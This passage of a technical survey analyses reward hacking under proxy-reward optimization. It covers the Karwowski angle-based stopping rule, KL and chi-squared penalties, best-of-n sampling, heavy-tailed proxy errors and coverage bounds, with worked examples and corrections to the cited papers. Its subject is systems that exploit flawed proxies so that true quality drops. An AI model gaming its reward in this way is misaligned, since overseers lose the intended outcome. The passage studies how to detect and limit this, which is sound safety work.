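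When the path turns onto a stretch that makes an angle φ with the proxy, the true return can fall along that stretch only if θ is greater than 90° − φ. On the edge in the three-answer example, 90° − φ is 5.2°, so the true return could fall there even if the proxy were very close to the true reward. But a large θ doesn't guarantee a fall, since the true reward may lie on the other side of the proxy. For example, if the true reward were (0, 0.2, 1), which is 43.9° from the proxy, the true return would rise along the whole path and reach its maximum at "always C".

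Later stretches are riskier than earlier ones, because φ never decreases along the path. If some stretch were steeper than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would rise faster than the earlier stretch does. The polytope is convex, so that line would lie inside it, and steepest ascent would have taken it instead. Karwowski and colleagues infer that more optimization makes a drop in true return more likely. In three or more dimensions, though, the true return can fall along one face and rise again along the next.

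The guaranteed initial rise in true return also depends on starting in the interior. A system that starts by answering B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2 is already on the edge. Its true return starts at 0.84, and steepest ascent on the proxy lowers that return from the first step. A system that earlier training has made nearly deterministic may be in a similar position.

Karwowski and colleagues illustrate this rise and fall with two proxy rewards in an environment with two states and two actions. One proxy lies almost exactly halfway between the true reward and the other proxy, so it makes the smaller angle with the true reward (the paper's text swaps the two angles). Training on the other proxy, which makes the larger angle, first raises the true return and then lowers it, and ends at a different corner from training on the true reward.

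### How often the true return drops

To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues needed a dial for how hard an algorithm optimizes. They used two, each with a regularization strength α that keeps the policy random when it is large:

- Maximal causal entropy adds α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities to the reward at each step, then finds the best policy for the sum.
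- Boltzmann rationality first computes Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/α).

Optimization pressure, λ = e^(−α), runs from 0 for a uniformly random policy to 1 for an optimal one. Neither method follows steepest ascent exactly. In the three-answer example, both methods produce the same path of policies, which turns before reaching the edge, so the true return peaks at 0.526 rather than the 0.579 that steepest ascent reaches.

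The normalized drop height is the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure, after both rewards are rescaled so that the worst policy has a return of 0 and the best a return of 1. (An appendix of the paper gives the formula with the opposite sign.) In the three-answer example, the drop height is 0.326 with these methods and 0.379 with steepest ascent.

They ran the experiment on four kinds of environment:

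- gridworlds, from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14, in which an agent moves between squares or waits;
- cliff worlds, which are grids where an agent next to the bottom row slips into it half of the time;
- random environments with 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities;
- trees, in which each action leads down one branch, and half of the leaves return the agent to the root.

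For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random and set a random share of the values to zero. They then formed ten proxies on the straight line from the first to the second. They varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and tested 27 levels of optimization pressure. True reward dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points.

Karwowski and colleagues found the phenomenon in one case in five, and fairly call it common but not universal. But the figure depends heavily on how they chose the proxies. Two random rewards in a large environment are nearly always close to 90° apart, so the proxies on the line between them range from very good to very poor, and the experimenters set the proportions. Nobody knows what mix of angles there would be among proxies written by real designers.

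The drop height is positive for a proxy that lowers the true return from the start, even though that isn't a Goodhart curve. It measures the fall from the peak to the end of training, so it can also be positive when the final policy is better than the base policy. If C were worth 0.6 instead of 0.2 in the three-answer example, steepest ascent would raise the true return from 0.533 to 0.789 and then lower it to 0.6. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because the true return ends above the base policy's.

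In a second set of experiments, Karwowski and colleagues varied one property at a time. Proxies at larger angles to the true reward had larger drops, as the geometry predicts, and their peaks came at lower pressure. However, the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in drop height (correlation 0.29). This is not very surprising, because in the geometry the outcome also depends on which side of the proxy the true reward lies. The number of states made no clear difference. The paper calls the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but the correlation was −0.06, which is statistically detectable but negligible in practice. The correlation with the discount factor was also weak, at 0.07, with slightly smaller drops for agents that discount the future more.

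### When to stop

Someone who sees only the proxy can't tell whether a turn is harmful, but if they know the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy, they can identify when a turn could be harmful.

If a training step from policy π to policy π′ makes an angle φ with the proxy, and the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, then the angle between the step and the true reward is at most φ + θ. The step lowers the true return only if that angle exceeds 90°, so every step with φ below 90° − θ is safe. If φ is greater than 90° − θ, the step lowers the return under some reward within θ of the proxy. Tilting the proxy away from the step by θ gives such a reward.

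To apply this, an algorithm needs to measure φ. The gain in proxy return per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of the projected proxy, so the condition for stopping becomes

(J₁(π′) − J₁(π)) / ‖F′ − F‖ < sin θ · ‖projected proxy‖,

where J₁ is the proxy return, F and F′ are the occupancy measures of π and π′, and the double bars denote length. The optimizer stops before the first step that meets this condition. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the inequality reversed, so that it would continue exactly when it should stop.)

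In the three-answer example, 90° − θ is 35.7°. The first stretch runs parallel to the proxy, so φ is 0° and it is safe. On the edge, φ is 84.8°, so the optimizer stops at the turn with a true return of 0.579, the highest on the path. In the formula, the threshold is 0.633, and the proxy gains 0.779 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.071 on the edge.

Any assumed bound on θ between 5.2° and 90° leads to the same stopping point here. But a designer who believed the proxy was within 5° of the true reward would set the threshold at 85°, judge the edge safe and carry on to "always C". Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed bound is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

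If the bound is correct, the guarantee holds for any sequence of policies, whatever algorithm produced it, because the stopping rule checks each step separately. The paper also claims that if the algorithm's proxy gain per unit of distance never increases, as in steepest ascent, the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy in the sequence.

This further claim needs a stronger condition. Suppose that θ is 30° and that, in a plane, an optimizer takes one step of length 1 at 50° to the left of the proxy, then another at 61° to the right. The second step gains less proxy return than the first, as required, and the rule forbids it because 61° exceeds 60°. The step does slightly lower the return under one possible reward. But with rewards of length 1 and returns measured from the starting policy, the lowest true return under any reward within the cone rises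 from 0.17 to 0.92. Steepest ascent in a plane never zigzags like this, since it keeps turning in the same direction.

### What stopping costs

The rule stops if the next step would lower the return under at least one possible true reward, even if it would raise the return under the actual one. In the three-answer example, the reward (0, 0.2, 1) also lies within 54.3° of the proxy. If it were the true reward, stopping at the edge would give a true return of 0.62, while continuing to "always C" would give 1.

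According to the paper, continuing past the stopping point would lower the return under exactly one of the possible rewards and raise it under most others. This is true only when φ has barely passed the threshold. At a sharp turn, φ jumps. In the example, it jumps from 0° to 84.8°, and continuing would then lower the return under 45% of the directions within the cone.

Karwowski and colleagues also give a bound on regret, the true return lost by following a policy instead of the best one. If both projected rewards have length 1, then

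regret ≤ diameter of the polytope − ‖Fₙ − F₀‖ · cos θ,

where F₀ and Fₙ are the occupancy measures at the start and at the stopping point. The diameter limits how much true return there could be to gain, and the second term is what the ascent has already gained. In the units of the three-answer example, the bound at the edge is 0.88 and the actual regret is 0.42.

The second term is correct only while the path is straight. The paper states the bound for every policy that steepest ascent produces, but if the ascent continues to "always C", the formula gives 0.70 while the actual regret is 0.80. The bound is also loose, because the diameter can be as large as about 2/(1 − γ) in long-running tasks, and the gain before the first turn may be much smaller than that.

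Karwowski and colleagues repeated the earlier runs with the stopping rule, and none of them had a drop in true return. But stopping early lost some true return, and the amount varied a lot between environments. The table gives the average and median percentage lost, with a range where the two optimization methods differ.

| Environment | Average loss (%) | Median loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff worlds | 44 | 42–44 |
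| Gridworlds with a rewarded path | 41 | 36–37 |
| Other gridworlds | 29–31 | 21–22 |
| Trees | 20–21 | 9–10 |
| Random environments | 10 | 0.1 |

These figures leave out 320 data points where the implementation was numerically unstable. Results varied widely within each environment. Some runs lost practically all of the true return, while others gained from stopping, by as much as 62%. Losses were smaller when θ was small.

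In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues fit a line to the runs where full optimization did cause a drop in true return. The share of true return lost by stopping early is 0.388 minus 1.863 times the drop height, so the loss reaches zero at a drop height of about 0.21, a fifth of the whole range between the worst policy and the best. Most of the drops were much smaller than that, so even in these runs stopping early usually lost more true return than it saved, at least on the scale of these random rewards. Karwowski and colleagues were surprised by the size of the losses and recommend the method for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

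The rule is also hard to compute. It requires the occupancy measure of each policy, which can be calculated from the transition probabilities if they are known, or estimated with some noise from many trial runs. Projecting the reward requires a matrix calculation that becomes impractical with many states. Exact steepest ascent must also account for every face of a polytope whose number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, so the large experiment used the two regularized methods as approximations. The experimenters also knew the angles because they had written the true rewards themselves, whereas a designer would have to estimate them.

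### Training against the worst reward within the angle

The stopping rule considers only policies on one path. Karwowski and colleagues also look for the policy, on or off that path, with the highest worst-case true return over all rewards within θ of the proxy. They fix the length of the projected rewards, because otherwise multiplying a reward by a large number could make the worst case arbitrarily bad.

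The answer is a penalty. Split a policy's projected occupancy measure into one part parallel to the proxy and one part perpendicular to it. The policy with the best worst case is the one that maximizes

length of the parallel part − tan θ · length of the perpendicular part.

The parallel part can be negative only if the policy lies in the direction opposite to the proxy. The penalty arises because the worst reward in the cone leans away from the policy's perpendicular part as far as θ allows. A policy can earn a high proxy return with little risk by moving straight along the proxy, but moving sideways could be harmful. As θ grows, tan θ also grows, which leaves less freedom to move sideways.

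In the three-answer example, we can measure each policy's return from the base policy and give all candidate rewards the same length as the projected proxy:

| Policy | Gain in proxy return | Worst-case gain in true return |
|---|---|---|
| B with probability 0.474, otherwise C | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| always C | 0.37 | −0.21 |
| always B | 0.27 | −0.31 |

The stopping rule halts at the mixture of B and C that does best in the worst case. "Always B" is the best policy under the actual true reward, but the method rejects it because B ranks much lower under another reward in the cone. Hedging is sensible when the designer knows only the angle, and an angle of 54° provides little information about which answer to give.

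Every local maximum of the objective is a global maximum, because the minimum of several linear functions is concave (the paper's proof says convex, presumably by mistake). The objective also depends on where each candidate reward's zero is set. Adding a constant to one candidate doesn't change how it ranks policies, but it can change whether that candidate gives the lowest return. The formula uses projected rewards to fix the zero, which in the three-answer example amounts to measuring returns relative to the uniform base policy. To find the best guaranteed improvement on some other base policy, a designer would have to measure returns relative to that policy instead.

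*Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) studies the same kind of problem, but allows the true reward to lie anywhere in a ball around the given one. The worst case again becomes a penalty, this time on the length of the whole occupancy measure. A policy that concentrates on a few state-action pairs has a longer occupancy measure than one that spreads its visits evenly, so it receives a larger penalty. With a cone, the penalty doesn't apply to concentration in the proxy's direction.

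*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst reward among those that correlate with the proxy, which is closer to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. It trains a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the current policy's behavior from the reference policy's, and uses it to estimate how the two policies' occupancy measures differ, so it doesn't need the exact measures. In exchange, it has a weaker guarantee, first-order stationarity, which roughly means that training approaches a point where small changes bring no further improvement. That point may not be the best policy.

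### Is the angle the right measure?

Karwowski and colleagues also presented their work in an online post titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, and several readers questioned whether the angle between the proxy and true rewards captures what goes wrong in practice. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Goodhart's law concerns generalization, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true utility everywhere, maximizing it gives a true utility within 2ε of the best possible. The well-known failures don't meet this condition. When the British paid a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes was no longer even roughly the right measure.

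Extending the three-answer example to 1,000 answers shows that a small projected angle is no evidence that full optimization is safe. Suppose 500 answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and 500 are worthless, with a true reward of 0. The proxy matches the true reward on all of them except one worthless answer, which it scores at 1.1. The projected angle is only 4° because it averages over all the answers, but a system that maximizes the proxy will always give that one worthless answer and get a true return of 0.

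In this case, steepest ascent from the uniform policy first removes the other worthless answers, which brings the true return to 0.998. The next stretch, toward the overrated answer, makes an angle of 89.6° with the proxy. This exceeds the stopping rule's threshold of 86°, so the optimizer stops after losing almost no true return. The rule can thus handle a proxy that fails completely in one place, if the designer knows θ.

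The more serious problem is that a designer may not be able to know θ. In reply to Wentworth, one of the paper's authors pointed out that the angle gives equal weight to every state-action pair, while people usually judge a proxy by the behavior they have seen. Two rewards that agree on everything a system ordinarily does will seem close, but the angle between them will be large if they disagree about most of what it could do. A designer who estimated the angle from ordinary behavior would set θ too low, and the rule would permit the harmful steps.

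A second reader feared the opposite, that the rule would stop too early to be useful. In a Mario game with a proxy that rewards moving right, early training also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit than if he pressed buttons at random. If the optimizer had to guard against the possibility that the true reward is for falling into pits, it would have to stop before Mario learned to jump over the first one. Another reader answered that a bound on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. That is correct if θ is small enough, but the rule's usefulness then depends, again, on a good estimate. The heavy losses in the cliff worlds suggest that the worry has some basis.

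A third objection was that reinforcement learning on language models probably looks nothing like steepest ascent in the space of occupancy measures. The stopping guarantee still holds, because it applies to any sequence of policies, but the explanation of why true reward rises at first may not carry over. A small change to a network's parameters can move the policy's occupancy measure far across the polytope in an unexpected direction.

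The author who replied to Wentworth thought the results would be most useful when the distance to the true reward can be measured during training. Karwowski and colleagues sketch such a procedure, which assumes an oracle, such as costly expert review, that can supply a better proxy and a new bound on its angle to the true reward. The system follows steepest ascent until the next step might lower the true return, and only then asks the oracle for a better proxy. They prove that if the bound shrinks to zero with repeated requests, the procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward and never lowers the true return.

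In the three-answer example, the system makes its first request to the oracle at the edge, where the true return is 0.579. Suppose the oracle returns the proxy (0, 1, 0.5) and a bound of 19.1°, the exact angle between this proxy and the true reward. The fastest way to raise the new proxy is to move along the edge toward B. This step makes an angle of 60° with the new proxy, below the new threshold of 70.9°, so it is safe. The system continues until it reaches "always B", which has a true return of 1, even though C's reward under the final proxy is still more than twice its true value.

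## KL penalties, best-of-n sampling and the tails of the proxy's error

A language model answering a prompt makes the same kind of choice as in the three-answer example, but among an enormous number of possible answers. Developers usually keep the model close to a base policy, an earlier version of the same model, while they optimize the proxy. They can train the model with a penalty for moving away from the base policy, or they can leave the model unchanged, draw several answers from it and return the one with the highest proxy reward.

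### Weighting answers by the exponential of their proxy reward

The usual penalty is the KL divergence from the base policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), summed over all answers a.

It is zero when the two policies agree, and its unit is the nat. Training maximizes the proxy return minus 1/β times this divergence, so a larger β means harder optimization. If r(a) is the proxy reward, the best policy is

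π_β(a) = π₀(a) · exp(β · r(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes (ln Z − KL(π‖π_β))/β. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π_β.

In the three-answer example, the optimum changes with β as follows:

| β | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL (nats) | Proxy return | True return |
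|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.633 | 0.400 |
| 2.7 | 0.417 | 0.546 | 0.28 | 0.922 | 0.526 |
| 11 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.54 | 0.975 | 0.400 |
| 30 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.238 |

The true return rises and then falls for the same reason as under steepest ascent. C is exp(0.1β) times as likely as B. Once that ratio passes 3, near β = 11, the true return is below its starting value.

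### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. In the example, it returns A only if all n draws are A, which has probability (1/3)ⁿ, and C if any draw is C, which has probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. Otherwise it returns B. The true return is 0.444 for n = 2, falls back to the base policy's 0.4 for n = 3, and is 0.346 for n = 4.

It peaks lower than with the KL penalty because best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy rewards. B scores only slightly lower than C, which affects the exponential weights under the KL penalty but not best-of-n.

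Best-of-n also stays fairly close to the base policy in KL divergence. Beirami and others proved that the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is less than 6 nats for a thousand samples. Whether a divergence of a few nats is enough to do harm depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The proxy reward can be written as the true reward plus an error. A KL penalty can limit the damage only if a large rise in proxy return requires a large divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a large rise does not require a large divergence if the error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). A heavy-tailed error usually makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed too.

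Their construction is simple. Choose a gain M and a high threshold t, and let P(t) be the base policy's probability of an answer with proxy reward above t. Raise the total probability of those answers to M/t, keeping their relative probabilities, and scale all other answers down to make room. The proxy return rises by at least about M, because probability M/t moves to rewards of at least t. For large t, the KL cost is approximately

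(M/t) · ln(M / (t · P(t))).

If P(t) is a power law t^(−k), the logarithm grows like ln t, so after dividing by t the cost tends to zero. If P(t) is the exponential e^(−t), the logarithm grows like t and the cost tends to M. For a normal distribution, the logarithm grows like t², so the cost rises without limit.

The table gives the exact divergences for M = 10, with a power law t^(−3) and an exponential e^(−t). The last column is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability over the base policy's answers.

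| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL, exponential | KL, power law | Chi-squared, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.67 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.94 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10.00 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

With lighter tails, some other ways of achieving the same gain require less KL divergence, but all require some. Raising the mean by 10 takes at least 7.6 nats for the exponential and at least 50 nats for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

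If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the base policy has nearly the same true return. So a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy return with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in true return. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The result extends to language models that write one token at a time, provided that the reward depends only on the finished text. If we multiply the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its reward, the divergence between the new and original distributions of texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of rewards. The new distribution of texts then determines the token probabilities that produce it.

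The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the constant Z is infinite for every positive β, so the penalized objective has no maximum and many very different policies score arbitrarily well. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the proxy return and the divergence, in which case the true return might also rise.

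They are more worried about training that adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence near a fixed target. Once a model gets most of its proxy return from rare extreme answers, it can gain more by making those answers more extreme than by improving the ordinary ones. This is an informal argument from a toy model.

A penalty on chi-squared divergence blocks the construction in many cases. The construction's chi-squared divergence is approximately M²/(t² · P(t)), or M² · t^(k−2) for a power law. As t increases, this grows without limit if k is above 2 but vanishes if k is below 2. In general, whether the penalty works depends on the variance of the proxy reward under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the proxy return by more than the standard deviation of that reward times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If the variance is infinite, this bound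 no longer applies, and the chi-squared penalty fails as the KL penalty does.

Bounding the proxy reward also prevents the catastrophe, but when the true reward is heavy-tailed too, the bounded proxy ignores real differences between extreme outcomes. If developers clip the profits that a stock-trading agent trains on, for example, the agent has no incentive to limit how far a loss goes past the clipping threshold.

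### Light-tailed, independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the true return of the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

The last step of the printed proof seems circular, but there is a short proof from the independence of the true reward and the error. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the optimum multiplies the distribution of the true reward by exp(β · true reward) and, separately, that of the error by exp(β · error). At any given β, the true reward therefore has the same distribution as if the proxy had no error. The error only adds to the KL divergence. If both parts are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the expected true reward rises by β at a KL divergence of β² nats, half of which comes from raising the error.

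The tails must be lighter than every exponential, which is more than the paper's definition of "light" requires. For example, if the error has the exponential tail e^(−t) and the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, Z becomes infinite at β = 1, by which point the true return has risen by at most 1.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for the error to be unbiased. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If we keep only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a very high threshold, nearly all of them exceed it because of a large error, which is possible only if their true reward is at most 1. As the threshold rises, their average true reward approaches 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0) instead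 of growing indefinitely.

To find out which case applies in practice, the three authors examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, both small by today's standards. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous. Strictly, the reward can't be heavy-tailed when text length is limited, because there are only finitely many possible texts, so the relevant test is whether the scores follow a heavy tail up to very large values.

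Random sampling reveals little about extreme scores, so they also searched directly for texts that Starling rates highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, though a stronger search might find something worse.

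Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2022 that continuing to optimize against small reward models eventually lowers true reward. If reward models are light-tailed, something else must cause this decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of true quality, because the features that win undeserved reward may also make an answer worse. They can't rule out that the reward models in the 2022 study had heavier tails.

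### At most one turning point?

In the three-answer example, the true return rises and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, under best-of-n, the true return either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. The theorem also covers KL-penalized optima, and it requires only that the true reward be bounded and non-negative.

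The proof uses each answer's proxy percentile u, which is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. Let r(u) be the average true reward at percentile u. The percentile of the best of n draws has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the true return is the integral of r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹.

The stated conditions are too weak. Suppose that the true reward is 0 for the lower half of proxy scores, 1 for the next 40%, 0 for the next 9% and 1 for the top 1%. The highest scorers are excellent, but just below them are answers that fool the proxy. The true return of best-of-n is then

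0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

It changes direction twice, at n = 3 and n = 25. The printed proof relies on a theorem that when a function of u is averaged with weights such as uⁿ⁻¹, the average changes sign no more times as n varies than the function does as u varies. That theorem requires a fixed function, but the function in the proof, r(u) · (1/n + ln u), changes with n.

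The conclusion does hold if r has at most one turning point. Integrating by parts shows that the true return changes with n at the rate

∫ r′(u) · (−ln u) · uⁿ du,

where r′ is the slope of r. Suppose r rises up to some percentile u* and falls afterwards. Divide the integral by u*ⁿ, which doesn't affect its sign. As n grows, the positive contributions from below u* shrink and the negative ones from above u* grow, so the total can change sign only once. More generally, best-of-n has at most as many turning points as r, and the same is true of the KL-penalized optimum as β grows. The theorem thus needs a condition on how true quality varies with proxy score, which a designer can check only by measuring true quality.

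Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to choose how hard to optimize, which they call hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a one-time sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, the latter perhaps from a much more expensive reward model. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which the true return stops changing:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

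In the example with two turning points, this equation has one solution between 3 and 4 and another near 25. The second is the worst choice of n in that region, and even the first misses the gains at larger n. Someone who has the true scores can avoid this problem by computing the true return for every n of interest.

HedgeTune also tunes two variants of best-of-n:

- Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · proxy reward). With many draws it approaches the KL-penalized optimum with β = λ, so in the three-answer example it could reach a true return of 0.526, compared with 0.444 for ordinary best-of-n.
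- Best-of-Poisson draws one answer plus a random number from a Poisson distribution, then returns the one with the highest proxy reward. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same proxy return.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples.

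They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs labeled by a larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward. Where hacking appeared, tuning recovered the peak. In runs where the proxy disagreed with the larger model from the start, the best setting was no optimization.

### The same method on two different proxies

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through an example with five outputs, few enough to compute the results exactly. The example doesn't involve a language model, but it separates the effect of the optimization method from the effect of where the proxy is wrong.

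| Output | Base probability | True reward | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The base policy has a true return of 0.3085. The first proxy overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Optimizing it with a KL penalty raises the true return to 0.666 near β = 6, but the return drops to 0.398 at β = 20. Best-of-n reaches 0.680 at n = 8, then falls towards 0.1 as n grows and it selects e almost every time. This time best-of-n has the higher peak, so neither method is better for every proxy.

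The second proxy overrates a, the most common output. Both methods now lower the true return from the first step, and taking the best of two samples reduces it to 0.179. Khalaf and colleagues predict that the return will rise and then fall when true reward increases with proxy score at the lowest scores and decreases at the highest. Under the second proxy, true reward does increase from e to c and then decrease to a, but the return never rises because half of the base policy's answers are already past the turning point.

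A third method, which stands in for prompt changes, can only shift probability along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Under the first proxy, this limit keeps it from settling on e, and it ends with a true return of 0.603. Under the second, its true return falls to 0.042 despite the same limit, because a tight restriction does not protect against a serious error close to the base policy.

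Limiting KL divergence gives some protection if errors are bounded. If the error lies in a range of width W, Wahi shows that the gap between proxy and true return can exceed its value under the base policy by at most W · √(KL/2). This excludes catastrophic Goodhart, because a tiny divergence allows only a tiny increase in the gap. But the bound is loose. At 2 nats it equals W, which is no restriction, and guaranteeing growth of at most a tenth of W requires a divergence of at most 0.02 nats.

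A larger KL divergence from the base policy doesn't always mean a larger error either. Suppose there are three outputs, the base policy is uniform, and the proxy overrates only the second output, by 1. The policy (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) has a divergence of 0.280 nats, and the proxy overestimates its return by 0.15. The policy (0.333, 0.4, 0.267) has a divergence of only 0.013 nats, but the proxy overestimates its return by 0.4.

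### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

A designer who measures the proxy's error on the base policy's answers needs to know how far that measurement carries over to another policy. The coverage coefficient answers this. For a policy π it is

C(π) = the average, over π's own answers, of π(a)/π₀(a),

which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. A policy that always gives one answer has a coefficient of 1 divided by that answer's base probability. A low coefficient means that the base policy covers π well.

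If the proxy's mean squared error under the base policy is ε², its average absolute error under π is at most ε · √C(π), by Cauchy–Schwarz. In the three-answer example, ε is 0.465 and C(π) is 3 for "always C", so the bound is 0.81, and the actual error is 0.8.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore replace the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence. They use half the chi-squared divergence, which is close to the KL divergence for small changes. The optimum multiplies each answer's base probability by

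1 + β · (r(a) − c), or by 0 if that is negative,

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 10, this factor can't exceed 11, while the KL penalty allows factors of up to about 22,000. The proxy can still lead the policy astray, but it can't easily turn a very rare answer into a common one.

With this penalty, the policy in the three-answer example follows the steepest-ascent path through the polytope. The true return peaks at 0.579 instead of 0.526, and falls back to 0.4 at β = 15 instead of 11. If β rises to 30, the policy still ends at "always C".

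Huang and colleagues propose χPO, an algorithm that learns directly from pairs of answers that people have compared. It changes one line of DPO, a popular method that learns from the same kind of data with a KL penalty. DPO's training objective contains the logarithm of π(a)/π₀(a), and χPO adds the ratio itself to that logarithm, which amounts to using the KL and χ² penalties together.

With m comparisons and a suitable β, the true return of the χPO policy falls short of any chosen policy π* by at most a constant times √(C(π*)/m), with high probability. Only the policy one wants to compete with needs good coverage. DPO's guarantees depend on the worst coverage of any policy the model could represent. The χPO guarantee assumes that

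- people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one answer depend exponentially on the difference in true reward;
- the model can represent the optimal policy for the combined penalty;
- the rewards implied by the model's policies stay within a fixed range.

The constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, and the best β depends on coverage and returns that nobody knows in advance.

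The paper illustrates the difference with four answers. With m = 100, their base probabilities are 0.5, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.49, and their values are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The first is a safe answer. About 13% of the time, neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learned reward may then swap their values.

Suppose it does, and β is 10. The KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare answer a probability of 60% and has a true return of 0.20, below the base policy's 0.255. The χPO policy gives that answer a probability of only 3% and has a true return of 0.47. A stronger KL penalty would also have avoided the drop below the base policy, since β = 4.6 yields a true return of 0.42. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that no strength of KL penalty can match χPO in general.

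### What coverage means for best-of-n

The same quantity limits every method that samples from the base policy and scores the samples. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that for any such method and any attainable coverage level C of at least 16, there are a true reward and a proxy with mean squared error ε² for which the method earns at least ε√C/4 less true reward than some policy with coverage C or better. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the loss is at least 0.125. More samples can't remove this loss, because the proxy doesn't contain the information needed to avoid it.

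Best-of-n can match this limit only if the ratio π*(a)/π₀(a) is small for every answer, not just on average, and n suits the problem. The largest ratio can be much larger than the coverage coefficient. Suppose π* gives a probability of 1% to an answer that the base policy gives one time in a million, and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its largest ratio is 10,000, but its coverage coefficient is only about 101.

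Even with good coverage, a large n is harmful. Suppose the base policy gives a worthless answer one time in 10,000, and the proxy overrates that answer by 1, ranks it first, and is correct about all other answers. Then ε is only 0.01, but best-of-100 returns the worthless answer about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

To avoid this, Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm that applies the chi-squared penalty without any training. It draws many answers and accepts or rejects them at random, so that the accepted ones approximately follow the penalized optimum. They prove that it matches the ε√C limit up to a constant factor when the penalty is well chosen, and that extra samples don't make it worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while their algorithm's accuracy leveled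 off. The designer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, but no longer has to guess when to stop sampling.

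## How close a learned reward must be to the true one

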